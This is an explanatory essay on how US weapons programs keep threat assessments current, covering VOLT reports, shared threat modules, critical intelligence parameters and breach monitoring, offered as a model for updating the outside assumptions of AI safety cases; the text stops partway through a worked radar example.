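# Lifecycle threat assessments in US weapons programs as a model for updating the outside assumptions of AI safety cases

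## Why outside threats can undermine a standing safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have long written them, and developers of advanced AI systems have begun to. Part of the argument covers how engineers built the system and how it behaved in tests. Another part covers the world around the system, and that part can become false even if the system doesn't change.

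Arguments about weapons have the same weakness. Suppose a planner argues that a radar aircraft can patrol near enemy territory and return safely (the claim), because it tracked targets from 400 kilometers away in flight tests (the evidence) and no enemy missile reaches that far (the premise about the enemy). Suppose also that an AI developer argues that a model will not enable a novice to make a dangerous toxin, because novices who used it in a trial still failed at the laboratory work and nobody sells a service that would do that work for them. The first argument no longer holds if the enemy fields a missile with a range of 500 kilometers, and the second no longer holds if a company opens an automated laboratory that takes orders from anyone, even though the aircraft and the model have not changed and the test results are still accurate.

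An external premise is a statement about the world outside a system that a safety or survivability argument depends on. It might concern, for example, the weather, the power supply, or the habits of users. Premises about adversaries belong in a threat baseline, the agreed description of what adversaries can do now and will probably be able to do later. People design and judge the system against this baseline.

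If an enemy fields a missile with a longer range than a safety argument assumed, the argument's conclusion may still be true, because the missile may be easy to jam or the enemy may own only a few. But the argument no longer supports that conclusion, so somebody has to find a new reason to believe it, change the system, restrict its use or knowingly accept the risk. Outside changes like this are hard to notice. Inspections find cracked wings, and error logs may reveal a bad software update, but neither will reveal an enemy's new missile. Somebody has to look for new threats and know which arguments depend on their absence.

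Assumptions about adversaries are also less stable than assumptions about nature, because adversaries respond to what they see. Engineers may misjudge the storms a sea wall will face, but storms do not adapt to the wall. An enemy who has watched an aircraft fly for ten years can design a missile specifically to reach it, so a weapon's success may itself make assumptions about enemy threats go out of date sooner.

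Survivability, in the Pentagon's sense, is a system's ability to avoid or withstand attack and still do its mission. Weapons programs do not normally call their survivability arguments safety cases. Their closest equivalent to a finished safety case is the opinion of the Pentagon's independent test authority on whether a weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction that governs how the Department of Defense buys its largest weapons, requires this opinion before a large program moves beyond its first small production run.

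A weapon's survivability argument and an AI safety case each make a claim about future use, support it with tests that stand in for that use, and rely on a premise about opponents that no test of the system alone can confirm. In a survivability argument, the enemy attacks the weapon, and its owner and crew bear the loss. An AI safety case, by contrast, often concerns a person who uses the system to harm somebody else, although attackers may also try to steal or subvert it. The relevant outside facts for an AI system therefore include what a malicious user could buy, learn or combine with the model, as well as what hostile states can do.

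### The stages and people behind a US weapon

The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement. In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill that would make the newer name law (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). Most of the department's acquisition rules predate the order and use the older name.

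A weapon begins as a requirement, a statement of what the armed forces need to be able to do. Officials later turn it into performance figures for a particular system, such as its speed, its range and its probability of getting through enemy defenses. The program then passes through decision points, the most important being milestones A, B and C. At each one a single official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program may continue. The Department of Defense instruction addresses the threat at every stage, but gives it more weight at some stages than at others.

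| Point in the program | What it opens | Where the threat comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technologies and reduce risk | The projected threat and its effect on the proposed weapon |
| Milestone B | Full development, with the money to pay for it | Threat projections, as one of the risks the program must have dealt with |
| Milestone C | Early production, usually in small numbers | The status of critical intelligence parameters, which are stated thresholds on enemy capabilities |
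| Full-rate production decision | Production in quantity | Any newly validated threat environment that might make the weapon less effective |
| Operations and support | Use, maintenance and finally disposal | Evolving threats, as one of several possible reasons to revise the support plan |

Initial operational capability (IOC), the point at which forces can first use a system in operations, falls in the production stage. The responsible commander declares IOC once the first unit has the equipment and training to carry out missions. Sustainment follows, during which the service keeps the weapon supplied, repaired and ready until disposing of it.

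The instruction sets no milestone after the decision on full-rate production. Its pages on sustainment list evolving threats with other factors, such as budgets, training needs and changes in the industrial base, that may prompt a new plan for maintenance and supply. Anyone who wants to know whether the weapon would still survive against its enemies has to look elsewhere, chiefly to the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, the authoritative threat assessment that intelligence staff write for a major program.

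The program manager runs a weapon's development, production and sustainment, and answers to the milestone decision authority for cost, schedule and performance. Intelligence producers in the military services write the threat assessments. For example, the Office of Naval Intelligence writes them for the Navy, and analysts at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center contribute to those for the Air Force. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates the assessments for the largest programs, confirming that they are sound and that officials may base decisions on them.

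The Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC) is the senior military body that reviews requirements across the services. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the requirements system. The council managed that system for two decades. A new process replaced it in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the independent test authority and judges survivability.

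*Defense Intelligence* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, distinguishes two kinds of information that intelligence producers supply to weapons programs. Threat intelligence, which a threat baseline draws on, covers the capabilities and strategies an adversary could use to defeat or weaken a US mission. Intelligence mission data are the radar signatures, maps and similar technical information that a weapon itself uses once in service. At the time of the review, department guidance called for the intelligence inputs before milestone A and for checks or updates of most of them before milestones B and C, so a program could go years without a scheduled check.

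### How far the threat can move

The number of years depends on how long a program takes, and US programs take a long time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) reports that the average expected time from the start of a major program to delivery of a first capability is just over 12 years. The 43 major programs that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. For another 17 that had not reached it, the expected average was 149 months. The other 15 of the 75 programs had no reported date or a classified one.

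The 12-year figure is probably too low. It excludes six programs that have yet to set a new date, most of them because long delays forced them to replan. Others have postponed tests and production decisions without moving the IOC date that depends on them, and GAO expects the average to rise as those dates slip. The slowest programs matter most because they give adversaries the most time. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition executive recommended canceling the Next Generation Operational Control System, a Space Force program that had spent over $7 billion in more than 13 years of development. GAO blames development problems, not a changed threat, but any assumption about adversaries from the program's first year was by then 13 years old.

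Long programs do more damage because their requirements mostly do not change with the threat. The department fixes its baselines for cost, schedule and performance before design begins, and GAO warns that programs that build to requirements set years earlier risk delivering weapons that are already obsolete. GAO prefers the method it has observed at leading companies, which field a basic product early and revise requirements with each round of testing.

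However, there are good reasons to keep requirements fixed. A contractor cannot price or design a weapon whose specification keeps changing, and the Department of Defense instruction calls for requirements to be "firm and clearly stated" before companies bid for the development work. It also makes the service chiefs responsible for helping to control "requirements creep", the gradual addition of new demands that increases cost and delay. A program manager who hears that an enemy missile has gained range must therefore weigh the risk that the current design may not survive against the risk that redesigning for every such report may prevent the weapon from ever being finished. Much of the threat assessment process exists to decide which changes are serious enough to reopen the requirements.

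The other half of the problem is how quickly adversaries work. In 2016 GAO recorded the department's view that adversaries were developing new threats faster than the department could develop systems to counter them. This was a general judgment by a department that was trying to reform its own buying, and it did not include foreign development times to compare with American ones. But adversaries don't have to be faster to cause this problem. An adversary that took as long as the United States to develop a weapon, but started five years earlier, would still field it in the middle of an American program.

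The E-7 Wedgetail, a real radar aircraft, shows how awkward such cases are in practice. The Air Force began its program in February 2023 to replace the aging E-3 Sentry, choosing the existing British version with some American additions. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced it was canceling the purchase. Breaking Defense's *Air Force cancels E-7 Wedgetail citing survivability and cost concerns* (2025) reports that the official explanation combined doubts about survivability with significant delays and a rise in aircraft cost from $588 million to $724 million. The doubts concerned the advanced anti-aircraft weapons the US military expects to face in future wars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Kill E-7 Wedgetail Buy*.

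The E-7 is not a clean example of an assumption about the enemy that proved wrong, because officials cited cost and delay as well as the threat. Their explanation also leaves unclear whether enemy weapons had improved since 2023 or officials had come to take more seriously what they already knew. Congress barred the department from using appropriated funds to terminate the program, as GAO notes, and the administration later reversed course, according to Small Wars Journal's *What NATO’s Radar Plane Decision Really Signals* (2026). Still, the episode shows that officials can question the survivability of a mature design within two and a half years of starting to buy it.

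Buying faster would only partly help. The Pentagon has a quicker route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and fielding efforts that should take no more than five years. Of the 40 programs that GAO examined on this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with immature technologies, and some efforts have ended without producing anything that forces could field. Even a program that met the five-year limit would only shorten the wait before first use. Threats could still change during the years of service that follow, when the weapon is harder to modify.

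Those years can last several times as long as development. The B-52 bomber entered service in the 1950s, and the office now fitting it with a new radar told GAO that the upgrade would help provide a credible deterrent through 2050. The Air Force still trains pilots on the T-38C, which the program office for its intended successor describes as 60 years old. A trainer does not have to get past enemy defenses, so we can learn little about the threat from its age, but it shows how long the services keep an aircraft when the replacement is late.

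A program that started in 2026 and took the average 12 years would reach first use in 2038. If the weapon then served for 30 years, it would retire in 2068, and a threat baseline written at the start would have to describe enemy capabilities 42 years ahead. Intelligence analysts can't forecast that far with any confidence, but they can describe the present threat, project it over a shorter period, and revise the description as evidence comes in. For the same reason, AI researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers would keep revising after a system's release.

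## How the Pentagon produces and validates a threat baseline

Until 2017, each major US weapons program relied on a System Threat Assessment Report (STAR), which analysts rewrote about every two years. In it, they judged how well a potential adversary could neutralize or degrade the weapon. Officials used the report to write requirements and plan tests, according to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*, a page on a reference site about defense buying. Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) reports have since replaced STARs for the same purpose. Analysts assemble them from threat modules, each a reusable assessment of one class of threat. The finished reports go into an online library, where they are updated whenever one of their modules changes.

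### Why the Pentagon replaced its older threat reports

STARs often ran to more than 400 pages, and many repeated nearly the same material. *Threat Support Improvement for DoD Acquisition Programs* (Boggs, Gilbert, Reinhart and colleagues, 2014) lists seven recent STARs with a section on ground-based early warning radars, including those for the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the KC-46A tanker and the tail kit of the B61 nuclear bomb. A handful of radar experts had to review and update each section separately. That left them less time for new analysis, and reviewers who see almost the same text many times a year tend to read it less carefully. Some STARs still omitted major threat developments after numerous reviews.

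Separate reports could also contradict each other. Authors had no single official source on a topic, so two programs might receive substantially different assessments of the same radar, both considered valid for two years. Analysts could also give a single program one judgment when officials were setting its requirements and a different one when it reached operational testing.

STARs also came too late to influence the design. Policy required them at milestones B and C, after the JROC had approved the performance requirements most sensitive to the threat and engineers had made most of the design decisions. *Improving Threat Support for DoD Acquisition Programs* (Reinhart and Vanyo, 2017), written by two DIA officers, describes further faults. For example, some threat sections contained more history than forecast, although program officials often wanted projections for the next 20 years. The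 department was also planning to require STARs for more programs, and at milestone A as well, without giving the intelligence agencies more resources.

Boggs and colleagues proposed a central library of assessments that DIA would validate once for reuse in any program's report. They also wanted four reports for each program, which would grow from about 20 pages during the early comparison of possible weapons to just under 200 pages before testing. Report writers would describe each threat as "most likely" or "most stressing", to help officials separate the minimum performance they needed from the performance they would like.

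The department tested the new method in three pilot programs between June 2014 and March 2015. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, ordered the change in April 2015, and the services began writing VOLT reports in January 2017. They now write one kind of report instead of four different documents, and deliver it again as the program advances.

### From a request to an online report

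Suppose the Air Force starts a program to build the imaginary radar aircraft that must patrol beyond the reach of enemy missiles. The program office has an acquisition intelligence analyst who links it to the intelligence agencies. The office sends a request form and a description of the aircraft to the unit that provides its intelligence support. On the form, the office names the threats that most concern it and chooses how closely the report should fit the aircraft. It can also ask specific questions, such as how far away enemy fighters could detect the aircraft's radar signals in 2040.

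The analyst can also file a formal production requirement in COLISEUM, the online system that agencies use to manage such requests. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which offers optional advice to program managers, strongly encourages doing so. Even if no agency has the capacity to answer, a record of unmet requests helps the agencies argue for more resources.

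Reinhart and Vanyo list five decision points at which policy required a VOLT report in 2017. The earliest is the materiel development decision, which comes before milestone A and opens the search for a new weapon, so the aircraft's designers learn about the threat much earlier than they would have from a STAR. A program may also request a report at other times, such as before choosing between two airframes. The last required report comes at the full-rate production decision, so for most of the aircraft's service life the program depends on updates to the online library and on someone requesting another report.

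A Threat Steering Group meets to set the report's scope. Its members include the program manager or a representative, the capability developer who works on the requirements, a test representative from the service, the report's author and the official who will validate it. DOT&E also sends a representative if it oversees the program. The group identifies the aircraft's key performance parameters (the requirements it must meet to be worth having), its critical components and the threats to them. It also reviews the program's critical intelligence parameters.

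If the draft scope leaves out a weapon that the operational tests must include, the testers can object while the design is still easy to change. One weakness is that the program manager, who would have to find the money for any extra protection, helps decide which threats the report covers. The validator and the testers can resist a scope that is too narrow only if they know enough about the aircraft to see what is missing.

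The author then chooses the relevant modules from DIA's Defense Intelligence Threat Library. DIA planned about 300 of them, on topics such as air-to-air missiles, early warning radars, electronic warfare, laser weapons, cyberwarfare and adversary tactics. Specialists in scientific and technical intelligence write the modules, forecasting developments over the next 20 years and linking each forecast to the intelligence behind it.

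A module on air-to-air missiles contains the same text for every program, so the author must explain what it means for the program being assessed. Suppose the module forecasts that the longest missile range will grow from 350 to 500 kilometers. A tanker that stays 1,000 kilometers behind the front may need no change, but a radar aircraft that patrols 400 kilometers behind it would come within reach. The author relates each module to the aircraft's requirements in this way, and also answers the questions on the program office's request form.

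After validation, the program receives a fixed copy of the report for the record and a live copy on classified networks. Auditors can later use the fixed copy to learn what officials knew when they made a decision. The live copy always contains the newest version of each module, so when the missile specialists revise their module, the revision appears at once in every VOLT report that uses it. DIA also planned to let users subscribe to modules and receive a notice of each update.

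Replacing a module leaves the program-specific text around it unchanged. If the specialists raise their forecast from 500 kilometers to 600, the live report will contain the new figure beside an explanation written for the old one. Somebody has to notice the mismatch and work out what it means for the aircraft. The Department of the Air Force (2025) assigns this work to the program's analysts in its instruction on acquisition intelligence. They must update the program's assessments of current and future threats and plan how the program will use the threat baseline.

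Shared modules also spread mistakes. If specialists underestimate a missile in a module that 20 programs use, all 20 will underestimate it. Contradictions between STARs confused programs but could at least reveal that analysts disagreed.

DIA schedules an update of each module about every two years, or sooner if a threat changes significantly. The old STARs also had a two-year cycle, as did their main sources, the Capstone Threat Assessments, which were forecasts for whole areas of warfare. Information about a missile that just missed one Capstone update could take almost two years to appear in the next, and up to two more to reach a new edition of the STAR. The live library removes the second delay, but the first remains unless specialists learn of the missile and decide that it justifies an early update.

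Reinhart and Vanyo reported good early results. Authors delivered VOLT reports within 90 days, and in some cases within 30, and the threat content was on average more than a year newer than in STARs. However, the two officers had helped design the reform and were judging it only months after it began. They measured the speed of delivery and the age of the content, but not the accuracy of the forecasts. At the end of 2016, the library held just over 100 modules by specialists, with almost 200 more due in 2017. In the meantime, DIA converted old Capstone assessments into modules and approved other sources for topics that still had none.

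Managing the library centrally also lets DIA see which threats affect the most programs. This was difficult when separate offices wrote the STARs. DIA can now count how many reports rely on the module on early warning radars, for example, and assign its scarce specialists accordingly.

### How programs use the report

The guidebook matches VOLT reports with eight kinds of planning document, from the acquisition strategy to the test plan. *DoD Instruction 5000.86, Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) contains the binding rules for how officials deal with the threat in them. It applies across the Department of Defense and covers the full life of a weapon, and the under secretaries responsible for acquisition and for intelligence both approved it.

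The radar aircraft's requirements document must compare the threat with the aircraft's key performance parameters and lesser performance goals. If a parameter requires patrols at 400 kilometers and the report forecasts a 500-kilometer missile, the conflict should be visible before anyone signs a contract. Officials must make a similar comparison earlier, in the analysis of alternatives, where they weigh the aircraft against other ways to do the same job, such as satellites.

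The rule is more demanding for requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid. Officials must translate requirements into engineering specifications "that exceed threat parameters". For the radar aircraft, that might mean a radar that works from 550 kilometers away, or jamming equipment that can defeat the missile at a shorter distance. Under the instruction, the program chooses the approach and must find the money for it.

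The test plan must identify and budget for the threat representations the program will need, meaning physical stand-ins for enemy weapons and computer simulations of them. Early contact with intelligence staff matters because the program may have to acquire foreign equipment or commission a new simulation. If the report first mentions a missile a year before the tests, the testers may have no way to represent it.

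A module update reaches the live VOLT report at once, but the requirements document and the contract are separate and keep the old figures until officials decide to revise them. The department has automated only the first step in getting new threat information to the engineers.

### Who validates a report and what validation adds

The service intelligence centers produce VOLT reports, and the program's acquisition category determines who validates them. Category I programs are the major ones, expected to cost more than $525 million in research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. A Pentagon-level official makes the milestone decisions for category ID programs, while the service or agency that runs the program makes them for category IC. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, DIA validates the reports for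 category ID programs, and the service or agency validates those for category IC and below.

| Product | Who writes it | Who validates it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat module | Specialists in scientific and technical intelligence | DIA |
| VOLT report for a category ID program | Service intelligence center | DIA |
| VOLT report for a category IC program or below | Service intelligence center | The service or agency that runs the program |
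| Tailored assessment for a program without a formal report | The program's intelligence analyst | Nobody |

Two aircraft programs of equal cost can therefore have different validators, because the letter after the category number reflects who makes the decisions. A service that validates its own reports may have a motive to understate a threat that would make its weapon look inadequate, or to exaggerate one that would justify buying the weapon. But it cannot easily change the main forecasts, since they come from modules that DIA has validated. It has more freedom in choosing the modules and explaining what they mean for the program.

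In their 2014 proposal, Boggs and colleagues wanted DIA to verify that a program's report reflected the current assessments in the library and any late intelligence that would alter their judgments, which gives an idea of what a validator checks. A validator can establish that a report is complete and current, but nobody can verify in 2026 that a forecast about enemy missiles in 2046 is correct. DIA keeps the directive and instruction containing the detailed rules for VOLT reports on a classified network, so outsiders cannot see every test that validators apply.

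The guidebook calls the VOLT report the authoritative threat assessment for a program. Under the Air Force's instruction, an authoritative product must come from the organization that the Defense Intelligence Analysis Program recognizes as the authority on that kind of information. DIA manages this program to divide analytic work among itself, the military commands and the service intelligence centers. The responsible organization must also have vetted the product, settled any internal disagreement and used trusted tools and methods. Even if an outside expert had a better estimate of a missile's range, officials would still use the authoritative one until the responsible organization changed it.

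Without such a rule, a program manager could search for the analyst with the mildest view of the threat, and a contractor could search for the one whose view would require the most expensive equipment. Testers and designers would also have no common standard for deciding whether the aircraft was good enough. But the rule can also keep a mistaken official estimate in use while its critics try to persuade the organization that owns it.

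Threat analysis must also meet quality standards that are separate from validation. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts across the US intelligence agencies to describe the reliability of their sources, express their uncertainty and keep evidence distinct from assumptions and judgments. The Air Force requires its acquisition intelligence analysts to follow the directive, and applies it to simulations and databases of enemy weapons as well as to written reports. Analysts who suspect bias must report it through their chain of command or an ombudsman.

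The Air Force also wants program offices to understand how analysts derived a threat assessment, and calls this "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet." Analysts may have photographs, test data or even a captured example of an existing missile, but for one that an enemy might field in 2045, they have to reason from the enemy's research, industry and past behavior. An engineer who receives only the final figure of 500 kilometers cannot tell what kind of evidence supports it or how much margin the design needs.

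### Programs without a report of their own

According to AcqNotes, the milestone decision authority can waive the requirement for a program to have its own VOLT report, but if the program is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must also agree. This makes it harder for the official in charge of a program to exempt it from an inconvenient threat assessment. The Air Force requires any program seeking a waiver to record it in the acquisition strategy, where later reviewers can find it.

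The details of the waiver rules may have changed since then. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* repeats the requirement that programs under DOT&E oversight submit validated threat reports unless they have a specific waiver, citing DoD Instruction 5000.89. But DoD Instruction 5000.98 of December 2024 has replaced all DoD policy on operational testing, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025).

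Under the guidebook, programs may share a portfolio report if their weapons perform similarly, or if forces will use the weapons in the same way over a similar period. Two small transport aircraft that will fly the same routes from 2032 could reasonably share one. Sharing saves analysts' time, but the more programs a report covers, the less detail it can give on each. The largest programs, and any program on DOT&E's oversight list, must therefore each have their own report.

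The guidebook recommends VOLT reports for the faster buying routes (urgent purchases and the middle tier of acquisition), but only if the intelligence agencies can produce them. When they cannot, the program's own analyst can write a tailored assessment from finished intelligence, raw intelligence and public sources, but nobody validates it. For example, an Air Force analyst might write an Adversary Cyber Threat Assessment describing how hackers could attack a new data link. The guidebook notes that many program managers will accept such an assessment while they wait for a formal one.

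According to the guidebook, an unvalidated assessment is often better than none. A program that must choose a design next month cannot use a formal report that will arrive in three months. But a tailored assessment lacks the outside check that would catch an analyst's error, and its author works for the program whose weapon may look worse if the threat is serious. To partly address this, the guidebook asks analysts to share their tailored work with the intelligence centers whose reports they used. Specialists there may spot mistakes, and other programs facing the same threat can reuse the work.

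### Looking ten years past first use

A threat assessment also needs a time horizon. Instruction 5000.86 requires officials to focus on the emerging or future threat and to look at least as far as IOC plus 10 years. Before the instruction, STARs already contained forecasts for IOC and for ten years later. The instruction applies this horizon to the documents in which officials act on the threat, including requirements, designs and test plans.

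Suppose the radar aircraft program starts in 2026 and expects to reach IOC in 2038. Its officials must then consider the threat until at least 2048. If analysts forecast that the best enemy missile will have a range of 350 kilometers in 2038 and 500 in 2048, an aircraft that patrols at 400 kilometers would be out of reach when it entered service but within reach ten years later. Officials who follow the rule would see this problem, which they would miss if they considered only the threat in 2038. They can then ask for a more powerful radar, leave space for a later upgrade, or accept the risk and record their reasons.

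If the aircraft's IOC slipped from 2038 to 2041, the horizon would move from 2048 to 2051, and any plan that stopped at 2048 would fall short. A module might not reach even the original horizon. If specialists wrote one in 2026, it would cover the next 20 years, to 2046. The report's author would have to extend the forecast or wait for the module's next scheduled edition, which would reach 2048 if it appeared on time in 2028.

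If the aircraft served for 30 years, the ten-year minimum would cover only the first third of that time. Programs may look further ahead, but designing for the worst imaginable missile of the 2060s could make the aircraft unaffordable. Regular updates to the modules would help more, because by 2038 they would cover the period to 2058. The instruction sets no interval for these updates, so the later forecasts depend on when DIA updates the modules and whether each program is willing to read them.

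The 2020 text of the instruction was probably still in force in the spring of 2026. The Air Force cited that version in its own instruction of February 2025, and the Defense Acquisition University's log of major policy changes lists no revision between November 2024 and April 2026, although it might omit a minor one. Parts of the text are out of date because they refer officials to the manual and charter of the old joint requirements system, which the Joint Forces Requirement Process has replaced. The instruction's arrangements for a joint review when an enemy capability passes a critical threshold depend on the old system, but the ten-year rule does not.

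## How a threat is tied to a weapon's requirements

A threat report covers many enemy systems, and most changes in them do not affect a particular weapon. Analysts who study enemy missiles do not usually know how far from those missiles each American aircraft will patrol, so somebody has to tell them which kinds of change matter and how large a change must be to matter.

The Pentagon ties threats to a weapon's requirements with critical intelligence parameters (CIPs). A CIP replaces a general premise about the enemy, such as "no enemy missile can reach our patrol line", with a number that analysts can watch. For the imaginary radar aircraft, which patrols 400 kilometers behind the front, the CIP might be an enemy air-to-air missile range of 400 kilometers. The premise holds while analysts estimate that the longest-range enemy missile can fly 350 kilometers. If they later raise that estimate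 to 410, a CIP breach has occurred, and officials review the program.

### How the official definitions differ

The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) defines a CIP in two ways. In the glossary, which follows a DIA instruction, a CIP is any threat capability or threshold whose change could critically affect a proposed system's effectiveness and survivability. A later passage says more narrowly that a CIP clearly defines the level of performance at which a foreign system may compromise the US system's mission, given the requirements the US system has to meet. "Enemy jamming" could be a CIP under the glossary definition, but the narrower one also requires stating how powerful the jamming must be, which an analyst needs in order to know when to raise the alarm.

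The Department of Defense guidebook on intelligence support compares a CIP to an objective key performance parameter (KPP) for an enemy weapon. A US requirement usually has a minimum value that the weapon must reach and a better "objective" value that the service would like it to reach. An enemy engineer who wanted to defeat the radar aircraft would likewise aim for a missile range of at least 400 kilometers.

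The instruction that accompanies the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) widens the definition of a CIP to include a "technology development threshold". A CIP could then be an event in an enemy laboratory, such as the first successful test of a new rocket motor, years before any missile with that motor enters service. This gives a program more time to respond, but the evidence of a threat is weaker because many laboratory successes never become weapons.

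The definitions also differ on the effect of a breach. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (Instruction 5000.86, 2020) says that a CIP breach "will impede" the system's lethality, survivability, sustainability and technological advantage. The Space Force writes "may impede", which is more accurate because a missile that can reach the patrol line removes one reason to think the aircraft will survive, but the aircraft may still be able to jam it.

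Instruction 5000.86 refers readers to a DIA directive on a classified network for the formal definition, so these public versions may all be paraphrases. The name also varies, since the Space Force memorandum of April 2026 expands the abbreviation as "Capability Intelligence Parameters", while the instruction it amends, issued two months earlier, uses the usual term.

### From a requirement to a registered threshold

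According to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, if a system misses the minimum value of a validated KPP, the validation lapses and officials may reevaluate the whole program. This protects the service against a weapon that underperforms, but doesn't account for an enemy that is more capable than expected. The radar aircraft could keep passing every test of its requirement to track targets from 400 kilometers, long after an enemy missile had made it too dangerous to fly at that distance. A CIP therefore specifies the enemy performance at which meeting the KPP would no longer be enough.

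Not every KPP needs a reporting threshold. An earlier Department of the Air Force instruction required the command that would operate a weapon and the command that would manage its purchase to decide together, as early as possible in the weapon's life, which requirements were sensitive to the threat. The two commands then had to agree on "reporting thresholds" for those requirements. A requirement to approach a target undetected clearly has such a threshold, but a limit on fuel consumption probably doesn't, since no enemy radar or missile can make an engine burn more fuel.

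The 2025 instruction divides the work similarly. Intelligence analysts at the operating command, or the program's sponsors, develop CIPs soon after officials set the KPPs, and coordinate them with the service intelligence centers. The command that manages the purchase later refines or retires the CIPs as the program matures and the threat evolves. The Department of the Air Force suggests basing CIPs on the foreign capabilities of greatest concern, including their quantity, type, mix and technical characteristics. A CIP for an anti-tank missile might be a thickness of armor, while one for a warship might be the number of missiles an enemy can launch at once.

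People from several offices have to take part because none of them knows enough alone. The operating command knows how close to the enemy the aircraft must fly, the engineers know how visible it is to radar, and the intelligence analysts know what they can observe. A CIP can fail if any of this knowledge is missing. For example, a threshold for the quality of an enemy missile's software might be correct but useless if nobody can find out how good that software is.

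Sponsors who help set a threshold may be tempted to set it too high to postpone an awkward review. Two outside checks limit this. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018), DIA assesses the CIPs when officials review a requirements document, and reviewers can recommend new or updated ones. In the Space Force, the National Space Intelligence Center must validate the wording of each CIP.

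The program's analyst helps identify the CIPs and submits them to the intelligence agencies through COLISEUM, the online request system. The requirements document then cites the request number, program name, CIP number and threat topic. It must also briefly describe how each CIP relates to the KPP it supports and the possible effects of a breach. An official who reads a requirement can therefore find the assumption about the enemy that it rests on, and someone who learns of a new missile can find the requirements it affects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn sponsors that describing the effects of a breach may raise the document's classification. A list of CIPs would be useful to an enemy because it would show exactly how good a new weapon has to be.

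Despite the new requirements process, the Space Force still cites the manual in its February 2026 rules for monitoring CIPs. The place for tracking CIPs has changed, at least on paper. In 2021, under the Department of Defense guidebook, officials were supposed to track them in COLISEUM, with a copy on the program's page in DIA's Defense Intelligence Threat Library. The Space Force now calls the library the authoritative source for CIPs and their status. Because the library also holds the threat modules, a specialist who revises a missile's range should be able to see more easily which programs' thresholds the new figure affects.

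One enemy system can threaten weapons that belong to different services. An Air Force bomber and a Navy cruise missile, for example, might both depend on the same enemy radar having a limited range. Instruction 5000.86 therefore has the under secretary for acquisition set some CIPs for groups of programs across the services. Analysts could then monitor the radar for both programs together, although a shared threshold would have to suit the more vulnerable weapon.

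### How intelligence centers watch a threshold

The Department of the Air Force requires its two service intelligence centers, which cover air and space threats, to monitor CIPs continuously, review and update them periodically, forecast breaches, and notify programs when a breach occurs.

Continuous monitoring means analysts check new information against the thresholds as it arrives. If a photograph shows a larger fuel tank on an enemy missile, for example, they work out whether the missile could now fly 400 kilometers. The instruction calls this duty "resource dependent" and sets no minimum, so a center with too few analysts may do less of it. A program manager who hears nothing for a year therefore can't tell whether the missile is unchanged or nobody had time to look.

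Periodic reviews partly make up for this. A comprehensive review can catch slow changes that no single report made obvious, such as five years of small improvements to the same missile. It can also catch a threshold that is outdated because the American side has changed. If commanders move the patrol line forward to 350 kilometers, a CIP of 400 kilometers is too high even though the enemy has done nothing. The instruction does not specify how often the centers must carry out these reviews.

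The centers issue a breach forecast to warn a program that an enemy capability will probably pass the threshold, so that the program can adjust first. They are required to do this only "as able". They must also issue a breach notice once an enemy capability has passed the threshold, and the instruction does not qualify this duty.

The Space Force asks its own center to warn programs of "impending" breaches caused by a "demonstrated" foreign capability. The two words are hard to reconcile, because a 410-kilometer missile demonstrated in a flight test has arguably passed the threshold already. A warning at that point is still early if the enemy needs several more years to put the missile into service, but it comes later than a warning based on the enemy's research.

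A forecast helps more than a breach notice because most of the useful responses take time. Suppose new jamming equipment for the radar aircraft would take seven years to fund, design, test and install. An officer who receives a breach notice can move the patrol line back, add escorts, cancel some missions or accept the risk, but one who receives a forecast seven years earlier can also have the equipment ready. Under Instruction 5000.86, the heads of the military departments must compare the enemy's timeline with the program's, with the goal of planning and funding upgrades before a breach can occur. The Department of the Air Force wants forecasts good enough that programs adjust and "CIPs are never breached".

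However, forecasts are easier to dispute than notices, because a notice is based on something the enemy has already done. A program manager who does not want to pay for jamming equipment can argue that the enemy's forecast missile will be late or will never work, and may be right. Forecasts are therefore better for starting design work and reserving money, while notices are better for forcing a decision that officials have put off.

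### A worked example

This example uses real physics but an invented aircraft, radar and dates. A stealthy strike aircraft must release its weapon 100 kilometers from a target without being detected by an enemy radar beside the target. This requirement is the key performance parameter (KPP), and the program needs a critical intelligence parameter (CIP) for the radar.

A radar sends out a pulse that spreads as it travels, so the energy that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads again on the way back, which adds another square. The returning signal therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance. It also depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure in square meters of how large the aircraft looks to the radar. Together these facts mean that detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section:

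detection range = range against a 1 m² target × (radar cross-section in m²)^(1/4)

Detection range falls more slowly than radar cross-section, so stealth engineers must cut the cross-section to one-sixteenth of its original size to halve the range.

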